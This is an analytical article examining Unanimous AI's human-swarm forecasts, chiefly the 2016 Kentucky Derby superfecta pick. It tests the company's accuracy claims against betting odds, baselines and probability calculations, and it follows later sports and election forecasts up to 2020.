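# Louis Rosenberg's Swarm Forecasts and the 2016 Kentucky Derby Superfecta

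## How human swarms make forecasts, and the first public predictions up to April 2016

Unanimous AI is a San Francisco company that connects people online in groups, called human swarms, to answer questions together in real time. Since 2015 it has published the swarms' answers as forecasts of football games, film awards, elections and horse races. In May 2016, a swarm correctly predicted the first four horses of the Kentucky Derby in order. By then the company had been advertising its results for more than a year.

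Louis Rosenberg, an American engineer with a doctorate from Stanford, had already started Immersion, a maker of touch-feedback technology, when he founded Unanimous AI in 2014. He wanted to find out whether people can swarm as bees do, and whether a group that does so becomes smarter than its members, according to Unanimous AI's *Swarm A.I. Correctly Predicts the Kentucky Derby* (2016). In *Unanimous AI CEO Dr. Louis Rosenberg on Human Swarming*, Danaylov (2015) reported that Rosenberg also hoped swarms might buy humanity some time against the growing power of software AI. Rosenberg told Digital Journal that amplifying people instead of replacing them is "a safer and smarter path forward".

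### A session on UNU

UNU, later renamed Swarm AI, was the company's first public platform for human swarms. Rosenberg (2016) described how it worked. Everyone logs in at the same time and sees the same screen, which shows a question, possible answers arranged around the edge, and a puck in the middle. In one of his examples, 90 people had to choose which of six options should be Congress's top priority. Each person uses a mouse or touchscreen to move a small graphical magnet, placing it beside the puck to pull the puck in the direction they want. The software gives the puck mass, damping and friction, so it behaves like a physical object that many people are dragging at once.

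The magnet's position sets both the direction and the strength of a person's pull. Rosenberg and Pescetelli (2017) explained in *Amplifying Prediction Accuracy using Swarm A.I.* that the force grows as the magnet gets closer to the puck's rim. People can therefore move the magnet closer or farther away to show how firm their opinion is. Because the puck keeps moving, anyone who stops adjusting their magnet soon loses influence. People can change their pull every 200 milliseconds.

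Participants can also change sides. A racing fan whose horse has no chance may start pulling for a rival to stop the horse they like least. Every pull helps some answers and works against others. If six answers are spaced evenly around a circle, a full pull toward one is also half a pull toward each of its neighbours, half a pull against the next answer on either side, and a full pull against the answer directly opposite. Rosenberg likens this to the way nerve cells both excite and inhibit one another, and argues that it makes deadlock less likely. It also means that an answer can benefit from having popular neighbours, so the order around the circle may matter a little. The session ends when the puck reaches an answer, usually in under a minute.

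A reporter who joined a session of 50 volunteers in late January 2016 compared it to using a Ouija board. In The Next Web's *Unanimous A.I. treats humans like bees to make better decisions* (2016), the reporter described a swarm that overwhelmingly believed Bernie Sanders would win the Democratic nomination and then beat Donald Trump. Half of the participants were Democrats and 17% were Republicans. Sanders lost the nomination to Hillary Clinton.

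### Why a swarm might beat a vote

Swarms compete with polls and prediction markets as ways to make group forecasts. A poll counts answers that people give separately. The classic demonstration is Francis Galton's 1907 report on 787 people's guesses of the weight of an ox at a livestock fair, in which the middle guess was better than the vast majority of the individual ones. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's estimate. Traders respond to one another, but one trade at a time. In a swarm, everybody acts at once and watches the effect. eTeknix's *An AI Tries to Predict the Academy Awards Results* reprinted a comment by Marie desJardins, an AI professor at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, who called this "a clever kind of crowdsourcing" in which users see what all the others are advocating instead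 of voting once and independently.

Rosenberg models human swarms on honeybees. When a colony needs a new home, scout bees search an area of about 30 square miles and find dozens of candidate sites. Each scout signals its preference by vibrating its body in a waggle dance, and the signals compete until enough scouts back one site. Rosenberg cites the biologist Thomas Seeley's finding that the bees choose the best site more than 80% of the time. He argues that evolution, over millions of years, gave birds and bees a better way to decide than taking surveys.

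The more specific argument for swarms is that an ordinary vote gives a wild guess the same weight as a firm conviction, while the magnets let conviction count for more. A vote also records only first preferences. The racing journalist Bill Finley (2017) gave the example of 40 handicappers, of whom 15 like one horse, 10 another and 8 a third. A poll would only show that split. In a swarm, supporters of the less popular horses have to shift their support to another horse, and Rosenberg told Finley that the puck settles on the answer the group can best agree on, which is not always the most popular one.

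Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that the answer will be more accurate. Galton's crowd did well partly because people erred independently, so guesses that were too high offset those that were too low. When everyone can see the puck, that independence is lost, and an early move in one direction may attract followers. The company's researchers later treated this as a problem. Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023), in *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study*, recommended their newer chat-based method partly because each person hears from only a few others, which limits the effect of early views and strong personalities. Bees also have an advantage over sports fans because their scouts have visited the sites, whereas fans are predicting a game that hasn't been played.

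The important comparison is between a swarm and a majority vote of the same people. Unanimous AI published an early one for the 2015 Oscars. According to its *A.I. and THE OSCARS*, a group of casual moviegoers forecast 15 awards. Individually they averaged 6 correct, and the best of them got 9. Taking the group's most popular answer in each category gave 7 correct, while the swarm got 11. The New York Times got 9. This is the right kind of evidence, but it comes from a single night and rests on a gap of four awards between the swarm and the vote.

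### The college bowl games

In early 2016, the company's most advertised forecast was for American college football's bowl season, the showpiece games played around New Year. A swarm of fans recruited on Reddit picked winners against the spread, a points margin that bookmakers set to make the two sides of a bet about equally likely to win. Picking the stronger team is therefore not enough. The company later said the swarm was 70% accurate and earned a 34% return.

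Unanimous AI's main account, *75 Fans crush ESPN's predictions by using Swarm A.I.*, reports that the swarm made nine picks against the spread and got six right, or 67%. Before the semi-finals, the swarm also correctly picked Alabama, a favourite, as national champion, which made seven correct picks out of ten. Rosenberg and Pescetelli nevertheless described the test as ten bowl games against the spread. The main account gives the number of fans as 75, while Unanimous AI's *How 68 Redditors beat ESPN, Sports Illustrated & the Bleacher Report*, written after the first game, gives it as 68.

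The comparison groups were the same fans answering a survey, who averaged 4.64 right out of nine, and experts at the sports network ESPN, who got five right. FiveThirtyEight, Nate Silver's statistical news site, made only three picks and got one right. When the company converted these scores into betting returns, it credited both the average fan and ESPN with four wins out of nine and a loss of 16%. But at the usual odds, 4.64 wins would have meant a loss of less than 2%, and five wins would have made a small profit. The swarm still comes out ahead, but its lead is much smaller than in the company's figures.

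How impressive is seven out of ten? Suppose someone picks by flipping a coin. Ten flips can come out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely ways. Of these, 120 contain exactly seven correct picks, 45 contain eight, 10 contain nine and 1 contains all ten, so

P(7 or more right out of 10) = (120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 176 / 1,024 ≈ 17%.

About one in six people flipping coins would do as well as the swarm. For the nine games against the spread alone, the chance of getting six or more right by flipping coins is 130 in 512, or about 25%.

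This does not mean that the swarm was guessing, since a forecaster who is right 70% of the time would also get seven out of ten quite often. Ten picks are too few to distinguish the two, and the usual 95% confidence interval for seven out of ten runs from about 35% to 93%. If the swarm had gotten 35 out of 50 right, the same 70%, the chance of doing at least that well by flipping coins would have been about one in 300. Ten picks are also too few to show whether the method makes money. Bettors typically put up $110 to win $100, as *The Wisdom of Crowds Redux* (2017), a blog post on football betting, explains, so they have to win 110 bets out of every 210, or 52.4%, to break even.

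The blog post also shows how easily football betting can produce a good-looking record. Its author looked at professional games in which the spread had moved by at least a point late in the week, and found that betting against the public's money would have won 54 times and lost 32. That is a 63% success rate, over far more games than the swarm's ten.

### The Super Bowl bets

The next test, which was larger and better documented, used proposition bets (prop bets). These are bets on particular events in a game, such as who scores first or what colour of sports drink the players pour over the winning coach. In *Crowds vs swarms, a comparison of intelligence*, Rosenberg, Baltaxe and Pescetelli (2016) compared a swarm of 29 football fans with 469 individuals on 20 such bets. They reported that the swarm got 68% correct and the individuals 47%.

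The game was between the Denver Broncos and the Carolina Panthers on February 7, 2016, and the company recorded the swarm's picks two days earlier. Finley's racing article mistakenly dates this result to 2017, but the researchers presented their paper in October 2016, before the 2017 game.

Unanimous AI's *Swarm A.I. takes on the masses… and WINS* reports that the swarm won 13 of 19 bets, for a return of 35.6%. Only 4 of the 469 individuals did better. A twentieth bet, on how the Panthers' quarterback Cam Newton would celebrate a rushing touchdown, was void because he did not score one. At the standard odds, 13 wins would have returned about 31%, so the swarm was probably not just collecting small payouts on heavy favourites.

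The comparison with the "crowd" is weaker than it sounds. The 47% is the average score of the 469 people, nine right out of 19, rather than the score of their majority vote, which a pollster would have used. The paper stresses that the crowd was 16 times larger than the swarm, but adding people doesn't improve an average of individual scores, though it can improve a majority vote. The individuals were also different people from the swarm, and they had entered an online contest for a $500 prize, although Unanimous AI's *2016 Year in Predictions* (2016) calls them "randomly selected football fans".

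If all the bets were even, a coin-flipper would get 13 or more out of 19 right about 8% of the time. Adding the bowl season makes 20 right out of 29, and a score at least that high would happen by chance about 3% of the time. This is suggestive, but it would be stronger evidence if the company had run no other tests. By the end of 2015 it was also claiming successes on the World Series, the NBA Finals, the Stanley Cup and the box office of a Star Wars film. With five ten-game tests, the chance that coin-flipping produces at least one score of seven or better is about 61%. Judging the record fairly requires the whole list of predictions, including the misses, and the company's review of its 2016 predictions leaves out the swarm that picked Sanders.

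### The 2016 Oscars

The Academy Awards took place three weeks after the Super Bowl. Newsweek had published the picks of a swarm of 50 movie fans the week before the ceremony. Unanimous AI's *Swarm Intelligence vs the Experts on Oscar Predictions* reported that the swarm got 13 of 17 categories right, or 76%, compared with 66.7% for FiveThirtyEight. The company later advertised this as a victory over FiveThirtyEight's forecasters.

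But FiveThirtyEight had forecast only the six major categories, so its 66.7% is four out of six. Unanimous AI had published picks for the same six before the ceremony. The table compares these picks with FiveThirtyEight's final picks (Jezebel, *Here Are the Finalized Oscars Picks From FiveThirtyEight*), the winners (Michigan Public, *'Spotlight' Wins Best Picture At 2016 Academy Awards*, 2016), and an ordinary online vote (The Numbers, *Predicted vs. Actual Oscar Winners*, 2016).

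| Award | Winner | UNU swarm | FiveThirtyEight | Online vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | *Spotlight* | *The Revenant* | *The Revenant* | *The Revenant* |
| Director | Iñárritu | Iñárritu | Iñárritu | Iñárritu |
| Actress | Larson | Larson | Larson | Larson |
| Actor | DiCaprio | DiCaprio | DiCaprio | DiCaprio |
| Supporting actress | Vikander | Winslet | Vikander | Vikander |
| Supporting actor | Rylance | Stallone | Stallone | Stallone |
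| Right | | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

FiveThirtyEight beat the swarm by one award on the questions that both answered. That margin is too small to prove that its model was better, and FiveThirtyEight itself hesitated between Vikander and Winslet. But the claim that the swarm beat FiveThirtyEight depends on comparing different sets of questions.

The same problem probably affects the other experts. The company scored critics at Rolling Stone, the Los Angeles Times and elsewhere at 63% or 67%. Neither score is possible with 17 awards, but 15 and 16 correct picks out of all 24 awards round to those figures. This suggests that the company graded the critics on the full list, including the short films that casual viewers and many critics find hard to predict. Variety's staff, working as a group, got 14 out of 17 right and beat the swarm.

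The online vote is the most useful baseline because it is a plain poll, which a swarm is supposed to improve on. It got 17 of the 24 awards right and missed all three for short films. If the company's "top 17" left out those three, as seems likely, the vote got at least 13 of the 17 right, compared with the swarm's 13.

In late April 2016, Hope Reese, a reporter at the technology site TechRepublic, challenged Rosenberg's company to forecast the Kentucky Derby.

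## The 2016 Kentucky Derby pick, its coverage and its real odds

The Kentucky Derby is a race for three-year-old thoroughbreds held every May at the Churchill Downs track in Louisville. Up to 20 horses run, far more than in most races, so the order of finish is unusually hard to predict. Reese asked for a superfecta, a bet on the first four finishers in exact order. David Baltaxe, the company's chief information officer, said his colleagues were reluctant because none of them knew anything about horse racing.

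The volunteers answered an online advertisement. CBS News' *Artificial intelligence* put their number at 20, and Finley reported that the company described them as racing enthusiasts. In a first session of about ten minutes on UNU, they narrowed the field and ranked their top four. According to Unanimous AI's press release, the group cut the 20 horses to four and then put them in order. But Finley, who interviewed Rosenberg, wrote that the group first cut the field to six and then chose the fourth-placed horse, the third, the second and the winner, in that order. Both accounts may be roughly right, since the group had at least one alternate.

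About a week later, the track drew the post positions, which set each horse's starting stall. The volunteers met for another ten minutes and replaced one of their four horses with an alternate. TechRepublic published the final list the day before the race: Nyquist, Exaggerator, Gun Runner and Mohaymen.

On May 7, 2016, the horses finished in that order. Nyquist, unbeaten in seven earlier races, beat Exaggerator, who had been 15th early on, by a length and a quarter. Gun Runner finished third, only a head in front of Mohaymen, according to Cindy's Horse Racing Website's *2016 Kentucky Derby Results* (2016), and the fifth horse, Suddenbreakingnews, was about a quarter of a length behind Gun Runner. With margins that small, a slightly different final few strides would have made the pick wrong. The first session's list would also have been wrong, because it included a horse that finished outside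 the top four.

Reese placed a $1 superfecta bet at the track, as Burton reported in *Pick 4* (2017), and got back $542.10. The company's staff bet $20 on the superfecta, which returned $10,842, and another $20 on the trifecta, the first three horses in order. Unanimous A.I.'s *Swarm Intelligence Nails Kentucky Derby Superfecta, turns $20 into $11,000* gives the total winnings as $12,822, though at the official payouts the two tickets were worth $12,576. The same post gives the return on the superfecta as 5,400%, but it was about 54,000%. Some of TechRepublic's readers also bet on the list. Unanimous A.I.'s *UNU wins again…* mentions a novice, Jeff Peltier, who had picked horses by their jockeys' "exotic" names the year before and this time bet $50 on the swarm's picks.

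### An IQ of 452

The company based its case for the swarm on a survey of the volunteers' individual picks. None of the volunteers placed all four horses correctly. When the researchers took the most popular picks, as an ordinary vote would, only Nyquist was in the right place. On average, the volunteers placed 23% of the horses correctly, or slightly less than one of the four.

Rosenberg turned these figures into what he called an Amplification Intelligence Quotient, the swarm's score divided by the average individual's:

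100% / 23% ≈ 4.35, or 435%.

He then took 104 as the average person's IQ and multiplied it by 4.35, which gave the swarm an IQ of 452 "in this context".

The wording "435% amplification" is wrong, because a score 4.35 times as high is an increase of 335%. A more serious problem is that IQ scores can't be multiplied. An IQ test ranks people against one another, on a scale set so that the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Someone with an IQ of 120 is not 20% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100. An IQ of 452 would be more than 23 standard deviations above the average, which no test could measure.

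The ratio also depends heavily on how hard the question is. If the volunteers had averaged 80% on an easier race, a perfect swarm would have had a ratio of only 125%, for an "IQ" of 130. If they had averaged 10%, its IQ would have been 1,040. The swarm's 100% score also comes from only four placings in one race. Mohaymen finished a head behind Gun Runner. Had he finished ahead, the swarm would have had two of the four placings right and, with the individuals' score unchanged, its IQ would have fallen to 226.

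Rosenberg called the calculation "a pretty fun way to look at it", and it is fair to take it that way. The more useful part of the company's case is the comparison with the group's own vote, which got one horse right while the swarm got four.

### How the press told it

The press release went out on May 9, and much of the coverage stayed close to it. In the summary for *Swarm AI Correctly Predicts Kentucky Derby Superfecta, Turns $20 Into $11,000* (2016), Slashdot, a site where readers discuss technology news, attributed to Yahoo a passage that matches the release almost word for word.

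Many outlets presented the pick as an achievement of artificial intelligence. CBS News introduced Unanimous AI as an "artificial intelligence company" and suggested that readers might have done well to base their bets on AI. Futurism's *‘Swarm Intelligence’ Predicts the Kentucky Derby’s First 4 Finishers, Wins $11000* said that the platform used a human swarm, but first gave examples of AI catching criminals in Japan and fighting poachers in Africa. The company encouraged this reading on its blog, where it called the pick "Artificial Intelligence history" and compared it with the forecast from Microsoft's Bing Predicts, which got only Nyquist right. The Christian Science Monitor credited "swarm intelligence" in its headline instead, which was more accurate because the software moved the puck while the volunteers supplied all the knowledge of horses. One Slashdot commenter suggested calling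 it C.I., for collective intelligence.

In Reese's original article, a skeptical expert said that if the method really worked, it would disrupt gambling markets. This is a standard argument against any betting system, because people would copy a working system's picks until the picks stopped paying. The press release quoted the remark and declared that the expert had been right. Later, in Cosmos' *Swarm intelligence pulls off Kentucky Derby betting coup*, Rosenberg himself said that the system could be a major disruption for gambling.

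Other details also varied between accounts. Emerj's *“Swarm Intelligence” Correctly Predicted a Superfecta* said that a $100 bet would have returned $540,000, ten times the real amount. Furness, in *Despite 540-to-1 odds, a swarm AI system correctly predicted the Kentucky Derby*, wrote that none of Churchill Downs' experts had picked the winner, while Emerj reported that one of the five had. Cosmos credited UNU with predicting Super Bowls, but Emerj acknowledged that a swarm had wrongly expected the New England Patriots to play in that year's game.

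None of these retellings mentioned how the betting public had ranked the horses.

### The favourites, in order

The table gives the morning line and the final odds for the swarm's four horses and their two nearest rivals. The morning line, as listed in Fortune's *Here Are the Betting Odds for This Year’s Kentucky Derby* (2016), is the track oddsmaker's estimate of what the odds will be, published before betting opens. The final odds are those at the close of betting, and they depend only on how much money people have bet on each horse. At odds of 3–1, a winning $1 bet earns a profit of $3.

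| Horse | Swarm's pick | Morning line | Final odds | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyquist | 1st | 3–1 | 2.3–1 | 1st |
| Exaggerator | 2nd | 8–1 | 5.1–1 | 2nd |
| Gun Runner | 3rd | 10–1 | 10.3–1 | 3rd |
| Mohaymen | 4th | 10–1 | 11.8–1 | 4th |
| Mor Spirit | – | 12–1 | 12.8–1 | 10th |
| Creator | – | 10–1 | 16.4–1 | 13th |

The swarm had picked the favourites, and the four horses that attracted the most money finished in the top four places, in order of the amount bet on them. Finley called the race "exceptionally formful", meaning that the results followed what the horses' records and odds suggested. He added that the system isn't designed to find longshots and would have had no chance of picking Mine That Bird, who won the 2009 Derby at odds of 50–1. TechRepublic, quoted in Slashdot's *Swarm AI Spectacularly Fails To Predict Kentucky Derby Winners A Second Time* (2017), later made a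 similar point that the 2016 field had been "top-heavy", with a few outstanding horses.

TechRepublic published the swarm's picks before betting closed, so the swarm could not have copied the final odds. But the morning line came out on May 4, just after the draw for post positions, and the swarm's second session also followed the draw. The participants were racing enthusiasts at their own computers and could easily have seen it. Someone who followed the morning line would have put Nyquist first and Exaggerator second, then chosen two of the three 10–1 horses for third and fourth. There are six ways to fill those two places, so a random choice would have matched the swarm's exact pick one time in six.

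Nyquist had plenty of doubters before the race, and Unanimous A.I. noted that no expert polled by the sports site SB Nation had picked him to win. He was the favourite, though, so anyone who bet on the favourite would have beaten them all. Tipsters have a reason to look beyond the favourites, since readers can find the odds for themselves and favourites pay little. The company's claim that UNU had beaten "the odds-makers and the experts alike" is only half right, because the swarm beat the experts by agreeing with the odds.

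### What the payout measures

No bookmaker set a price of 540 to 1 on the pick, although nearly every account treated that figure as the odds against it. Furness wrote that these were the odds of correctly predicting the top four, and The Conversation's *How swarming animals can help humans and AI make better decisions* later said that amateurs had pooled their knowledge to "beat the 541/1 odds". Cosmos reported that bookmakers paid out at 540 to one.

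American racetracks use parimutuel betting, in which the stakes go into a pool, the track takes a cut and the winners share the rest. For each $1 bet,

payout = (total pool − track's cut) / (money bet on the winning combination).

A Slashdot commenter explained this with a made-up example. Suppose people bet $600,000 on superfectas and the track keeps 10%, leaving $540,000. If there are 1,000 winning $1 tickets, each one pays $540. The payout depends on how popular the winning combination was, which is related to its chance of winning because people tend to bet on likely results, but isn't a direct measure of that chance. If twice as many people had bet on the same combination, the payout would have been about half as large, even though the combination's chance of winning would have been the same.

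The $542.10 superfecta payout was very small for a Derby. In *How Do The Kentucky Derby Payouts Add Up?*, Brinlee described gamblers groaning at the year's small payouts and explained that people who back a favourite share the pool with many others. The 2016 superfecta payout was the lowest of the ten that the racing writer Emily Shields listed for 2009 to 2018. The next lowest was $634.10 in 2015, when well-backed horses also filled the first four places. In 2018, when an 85–1 horse came fourth, a $1 ticket paid $19,618.20.

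### How likely was the pick?

The longest odds come from assuming that every horse is equally good. There are 20 possible winners, then 19 horses left for second place, 18 for third and 17 for fourth:

20 × 19 × 18 × 17 = 116,280.

A random pick would therefore be right one time in 116,280. A Slashdot commenter used roughly this number to show how impressive the swarm had been. Another replied that the number only applies if every horse has the same chance, which isn't true in a real race.

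A better estimate starts from the final odds. Nyquist's odds of 2.3–1 imply a chance of 1 / 3.3, or about 30%. The implied chances of all 20 horses add up to 122%, because the track's cut shortens the odds. Dividing each chance by 1.22 brings the total to 100% and gives Nyquist a 24.8% chance of winning, Exaggerator 13.4%, Gun Runner 7.3% and Mohaymen 6.4%.

The Harville formula, which the statistician David Harville published in 1973, extends these chances to the lower places. Once Nyquist has won, the other horses compete for second, and each keeps its strength relative to the rest. They had 75.2% of the winning chances between them, of which Exaggerator had 13.4 points, so Exaggerator's chance of coming second is 13.4 / 75.2, or about 18%. Doing the same for third and fourth gives

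P = 0.248 × (0.134 / 0.752) × (0.073 / 0.618) × (0.064 / 0.545) ≈ 0.0006,

or about 1 in 1,600.

According to the formula, no other order of four horses had a better chance than the swarm's pick, which was about 70 times as likely to come up as a random pick. It would still come up only about once in 1,600 such races, so the swarm was very lucky, as was everyone else who bet on the favourites in order.

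The figure is rough. The formula probably overstates favourites' chances of coming second or third, since a strong horse that fails to win has often had a bad race. But bettors tend to put too much money on longshots and too little on favourites, as another Slashdot commenter pointed out, so Nyquist's real chance of winning may have been higher than the odds imply.

The superfecta pool gives a second estimate of the odds. If the track kept about a fifth of the money, a payout of $542.10 on a $1 ticket means about one dollar in 680 was bet on this combination. Either bettors put too much money on the obvious order or the formula underestimates its probability. If the formula's 1 in 1,600 is right, the swarm's bet was poor value, since a ticket would have returned about a third of its price on average.

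### The odds, the swarm and the vote

The correct pick is good evidence that the swarm was not choosing at random, but hardly anyone thought that racing fans would. It does not show whether swarming adds any information beyond the odds, because the swarm and the betting public gave the same ranking. A swarm that only reproduced what bettors already believed would have picked these four horses, and one that knew more than bettors might have picked them too.

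One correct superfecta is weak evidence of skill, even for a very capable swarm. Suppose a swarm picked the superfecta correctly once every 800 races, twice as often as the favourites finished in order. A single correct pick would then be only twice as likely from that swarm as from someone copying the odds. Telling the two apart would take many races, especially ones where the swarm's picks differ from the favourites.

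In an ordinary vote, the same volunteers would have placed only Nyquist correctly. Neither that vote nor any member's own list followed the favourites, but on UNU the group arrived at the ranking that the whole betting public would settle on a day or so later. If swarming reliably moves a small group from a poor list to one as good as the odds, it would be useful, especially for questions on which nobody is taking bets.

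The comparison has a weakness because the company did not say when the volunteers filled in the survey, which Cosmos described as a post-race poll. The swarm revised its list after the draw, when the morning line was also available. If the volunteers gave their individual picks before the first session, their vote relied on older information than the swarm's final list, and some of the improvement may have come from the extra week. In that case, the fairest comparison would be between the vote and the swarm's first list, which had at most three horses right.

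One clear strength of the pick is that TechRepublic published a single list before the race, so the company could not have chosen its best attempt afterwards. One of the Slashdot sceptics asked for the same thing on a larger scale, with the swarm run on 30 or 40 races and the results published.

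## Public forecasts after the Derby, 2016 to 2026

### The 2017 Derby

Unanimous AI returned to the Kentucky Derby in 2017, this time in partnership with Churchill Downs. The swarm had 23 expert handicappers instead of the previous year's 20 enthusiasts, and customers of the track's betting site, TwinSpires, could join a pool that bet on the swarm's advice. Rosenberg told Finley that he would bet on the swarm's superfecta himself, as he had the year before. Unanimous AI listed Finley among the experts in the swarm, so he wasn't a detached observer.

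The experts met on UNU on the Wednesday before the race. They narrowed the field by answering questions about which horse was least likely to win, and the company had to repeat some questions before the group settled on an answer. They picked Classic Empire, McCraken, Irish War Cry and Always Dreaming, in that order.

On May 6, Always Dreaming won and Classic Empire came fourth. The swarm had picked two of the first four horses but put neither in the right place. A $1 superfecta ticket paid about $75,974, or 140 times as much as in 2016. The table uses the final odds from Cindy's Horse Racing Website's *2017 Kentucky Derby Results* (2017) and the swarm's full ranking, which Slashdot reproduced.

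| Horse | Swarm's pick | Final odds | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Dreaming | 4th | 4.5–1 | 1st |
| Irish War Cry | 3rd | 5–1 | 10th |
| Classic Empire | 1st | 6.5–1 | 4th |
| McCraken | 2nd | 7–1 | 8th |
| Battle of Midway | 8th | 40–1 | 3rd |
| Lookin At Lee | – | 33–1 | 2nd |

The swarm had again named the four horses with the shortest odds, but the betting public's order was slightly better. Betting on the favourite would have picked the winner, Always Dreaming, who was the fifth favourite in a row to win the race, according to Kentucky Derby's *Favored Always Dreaming Grabs the Roses Before Crowd of 158,070*. But the experts chose three days before betting closed, so they had less information than the final odds contain.

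Unanimous AI blamed a "flat and unpredictable field" in *Swarming the Kentucky Derby*. The company had called the race extremely competitive beforehand, so this was not just an excuse after the fact. But it had also reported a strong consensus that four horses had by far the best chances of finishing in the top four, and two of them finished eighth and tenth.

The company's main defence was that the swarm had picked two of the top four horses, while its members had averaged 1.6 on their own. This measure is more lenient than the 2016 test, which counted only exact placings. On that test, this swarm would have had a score, and an "IQ", of zero. Picking the four favourites would also have identified two of the top four.

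The company added that the TwinSpires pool would have won the superfecta if Lookin At Lee and Battle of Midway had swapped places. The two horses finished five lengths apart, and a pool that covers many combinations will come close to winning more often than a single pick. The swarm's ranking of 11 horses also included four of the first five finishers, but 11 horses drawn at random from the 20 would do at least that well about 22% of the time. More impressively, the swarm had named Battle of Midway as one of the four outsiders most likely to finish in the top four, and he came third at 40–1.

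After the 2017 race, the company concluded that "some outcomes are just not predictable." Morris (2017), in the Fortune article *Artificial Intelligence Fails on Kentucky Derby Predictions*, wrote that the company seemed to accept it had been lucky in 2016. That stretches a remark about the 2017 race. Still, if the swarm failed that year because the favourites ran badly, the same reasoning attributes its 2016 success to the favourites running well.

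The swarm made one other Triple Crown forecast, for the Preakness Stakes two weeks after the 2016 Derby. It found the race too uncertain for a superfecta pick and gave Exaggerator a 32% chance of an upset. Exaggerator won, and Unanimous A.I. headed its account "UNU wins again…". Declining to make a pick was sensible, but one race can't show whether a 32% forecast was right.

### Hockey, basketball and baseball

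Just after the 2016 Derby, a reporter from the technology site CNET asked for a forecast of ice hockey's Stanley Cup, when four teams were left. A swarm of 29 fans expected the Pittsburgh Penguins to beat the San Jose Sharks in the final, as Unanimous AI's *Swarm Intelligence taps Penguins to lift Stanley Cup* recorded in May. The swarm also predicted the length of each series and got both semi-finals exactly right, but the Penguins won the final in six games, not the seven it had predicted.

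Unanimous AI's *UNU nails Stanley Cup Predictions (95% accurate)* reported this miss and scored the swarm at 20 out of 21 possible games. The scoring is generous because it compares each team's predicted and actual number of wins. Someone who expected the Sharks to win the final in seven would still have gotten five of its seven possible games "right", only one fewer than the swarm. Better evidence for the swarm is that its forecast, published in advance, beat a vote of the same fans, whose most popular individual choice for champion was the Sharks.

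In *2016 Year in Predictions* (December 2016), Unanimous AI omitted the miss and claimed that UNU had predicted the exact number of games. Finley repeated the claim the following May.

The same year-end list leaves out the 2016 NBA Finals. In Unanimous AI's *A Swarm Intelligence Picks the NBA Finals* (2016), the swarm predicted that the Golden State Warriors would beat the Cleveland Cavaliers in six games, Stephen Curry would be the series MVP, and Kevin Durant would stay with Oklahoma City. The Cavaliers won in seven, LeBron James was MVP, and Durant joined the Warriors. Most experts had also picked the Warriors to win.

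The most impressive forecast of the year was about baseball. On August 3, 2016, a swarm of Boston Globe readers named nine of the ten teams that would reach the playoffs, including all of the last eight. It also predicted that the Chicago Cubs would beat the Cleveland Indians in the World Series in six games, and they won in seven. The Cubs were a natural choice because they finished with the best record in baseball, but the team with the best record had won the World Series only 19% of the time since 1994, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Three Reasons Baseball Defies Prediction Models* (2016). If the Indians had a one-in-four chance of winning their league once four teams were left in it, even someone who already knew the last eight teams would have had only about a 5% chance of naming both finalists and the champion.

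In 2017, Unanimous AI's baseball swarms made three different World Series forecasts. Before the season, *Unanimous A.I. Releases its 2017 MLB Predictions* (2017) predicted that the Cubs would beat the Boston Red Sox. On August 23, a swarm picked the Los Angeles Dodgers over the Houston Astros. In October, *Swarming MLB* (2017) predicted that the Indians would beat the Dodgers. The Astros beat the Dodgers, so all three forecasts had the wrong champion. Once the two finalists were known, the company published another post with the main title *Swarming MLB* and the subtitle "AI Nails World Series Teams", which described the August forecast and did not mention the other two.

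The August swarm deserves some credit because it also named every division winner and wild card. But the company had tried three times, which a reader who saw only the last post would not know.

Unanimous AI reported in *UNU Picks the Final Four in the NBA Playoffs* that a swarm had correctly predicted 11 of the first 12 series of the 2017 playoffs. Picking the higher-seeded team in every series would also have gotten 11 right.

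### Elections

TechRepublic and Unanimous AI ran three swarms on the 2016 US presidential election. In the week before the vote, TechRepublic (2016) reported that the last swarm, with 45 participants, expected Hillary Clinton to beat Donald Trump "by a little". At the time, FiveThirtyEight gave Clinton a 77.8% chance of winning. The swarm was 46% Democrats and 24% Republicans, but many other forecasters also wrongly favored Clinton, so this imbalance may not explain the swarm's error.

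On Election Day, Unanimous AI asked a swarm about the popular vote instead. The swarm predicted that Clinton would win by 3.7 percentage points, and she won by 2.1. The company noted in *UNU ponders the POLLS on Election Day* (2016) that it had not asked about all 50 states, which decide the presidency. It later mentioned its correct popular-vote forecast but not TechRepublic's swarm, which had been asked who would win the election.

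Unanimous AI (2020) wrote that in 2016 it had made headlines by "correctly predicting the rise of Donald Trump". This echoes the title of its December 2015 post, *A Swarm Intelligence Predicted the Rise of Donald Trump* (2015). By then Trump had led the Republican polls for months, and predicting his rise was not the same as predicting that he would win the election. When journalists reported swarms' answers on who would become president, the swarms chose Bernie Sanders in January 2016 and Clinton in November.

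After the other upset of 2016, Britain's vote to leave the European Union, Unanimous AI gathered 46 Americans and asked them what the result meant for the EU. The company's post about this did not include a forecast of the vote itself.

Two more successes on the year-end list were easier than they looked. In early December 2016, a swarm of 75 people predicted that Time magazine would name Trump its Person of the Year, and the company contrasted this with a large online poll that favoured India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. But Time had given the title to the winner of each of the previous four presidential elections. Another swarm predicted that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates by a quarter of a point, the size of every increase since 2004.

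The 2020 election forecast is much stronger. On September 21, six weeks before the vote, the company predicted the winners of 11 battleground states and got all 11 right. It picked Joe Biden in New Hampshire, Minnesota, Michigan, Wisconsin, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Arizona, and Trump in North Carolina, Florida, Ohio and Texas. Predicting that each state would vote for the same party as in 2016 would have gotten seven right, and FiveThirtyEight's final forecast got nine, missing Florida and North Carolina.

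Unanimous AI (2020) announced, "The Polls Got it Wrong. Unanimous AI was Perfect!", quoting a Wall Street Journal report on its success. The forecast picked every winner correctly but got some of the margins wrong. It predicted that Biden would win each of his seven states by more than two points, but he won Arizona by only 0.3 points, Wisconsin by 0.6 and Pennsylvania by 1.2. It predicted a margin of under two points in Florida, where Trump won by 3.4. It also left out Georgia, the closest state of all. States tend to swing together, so 11 correct calls are weaker evidence than 11 independent ones, but the swarm did better than the best-known model on the same questions.

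### The Oscars after 2016

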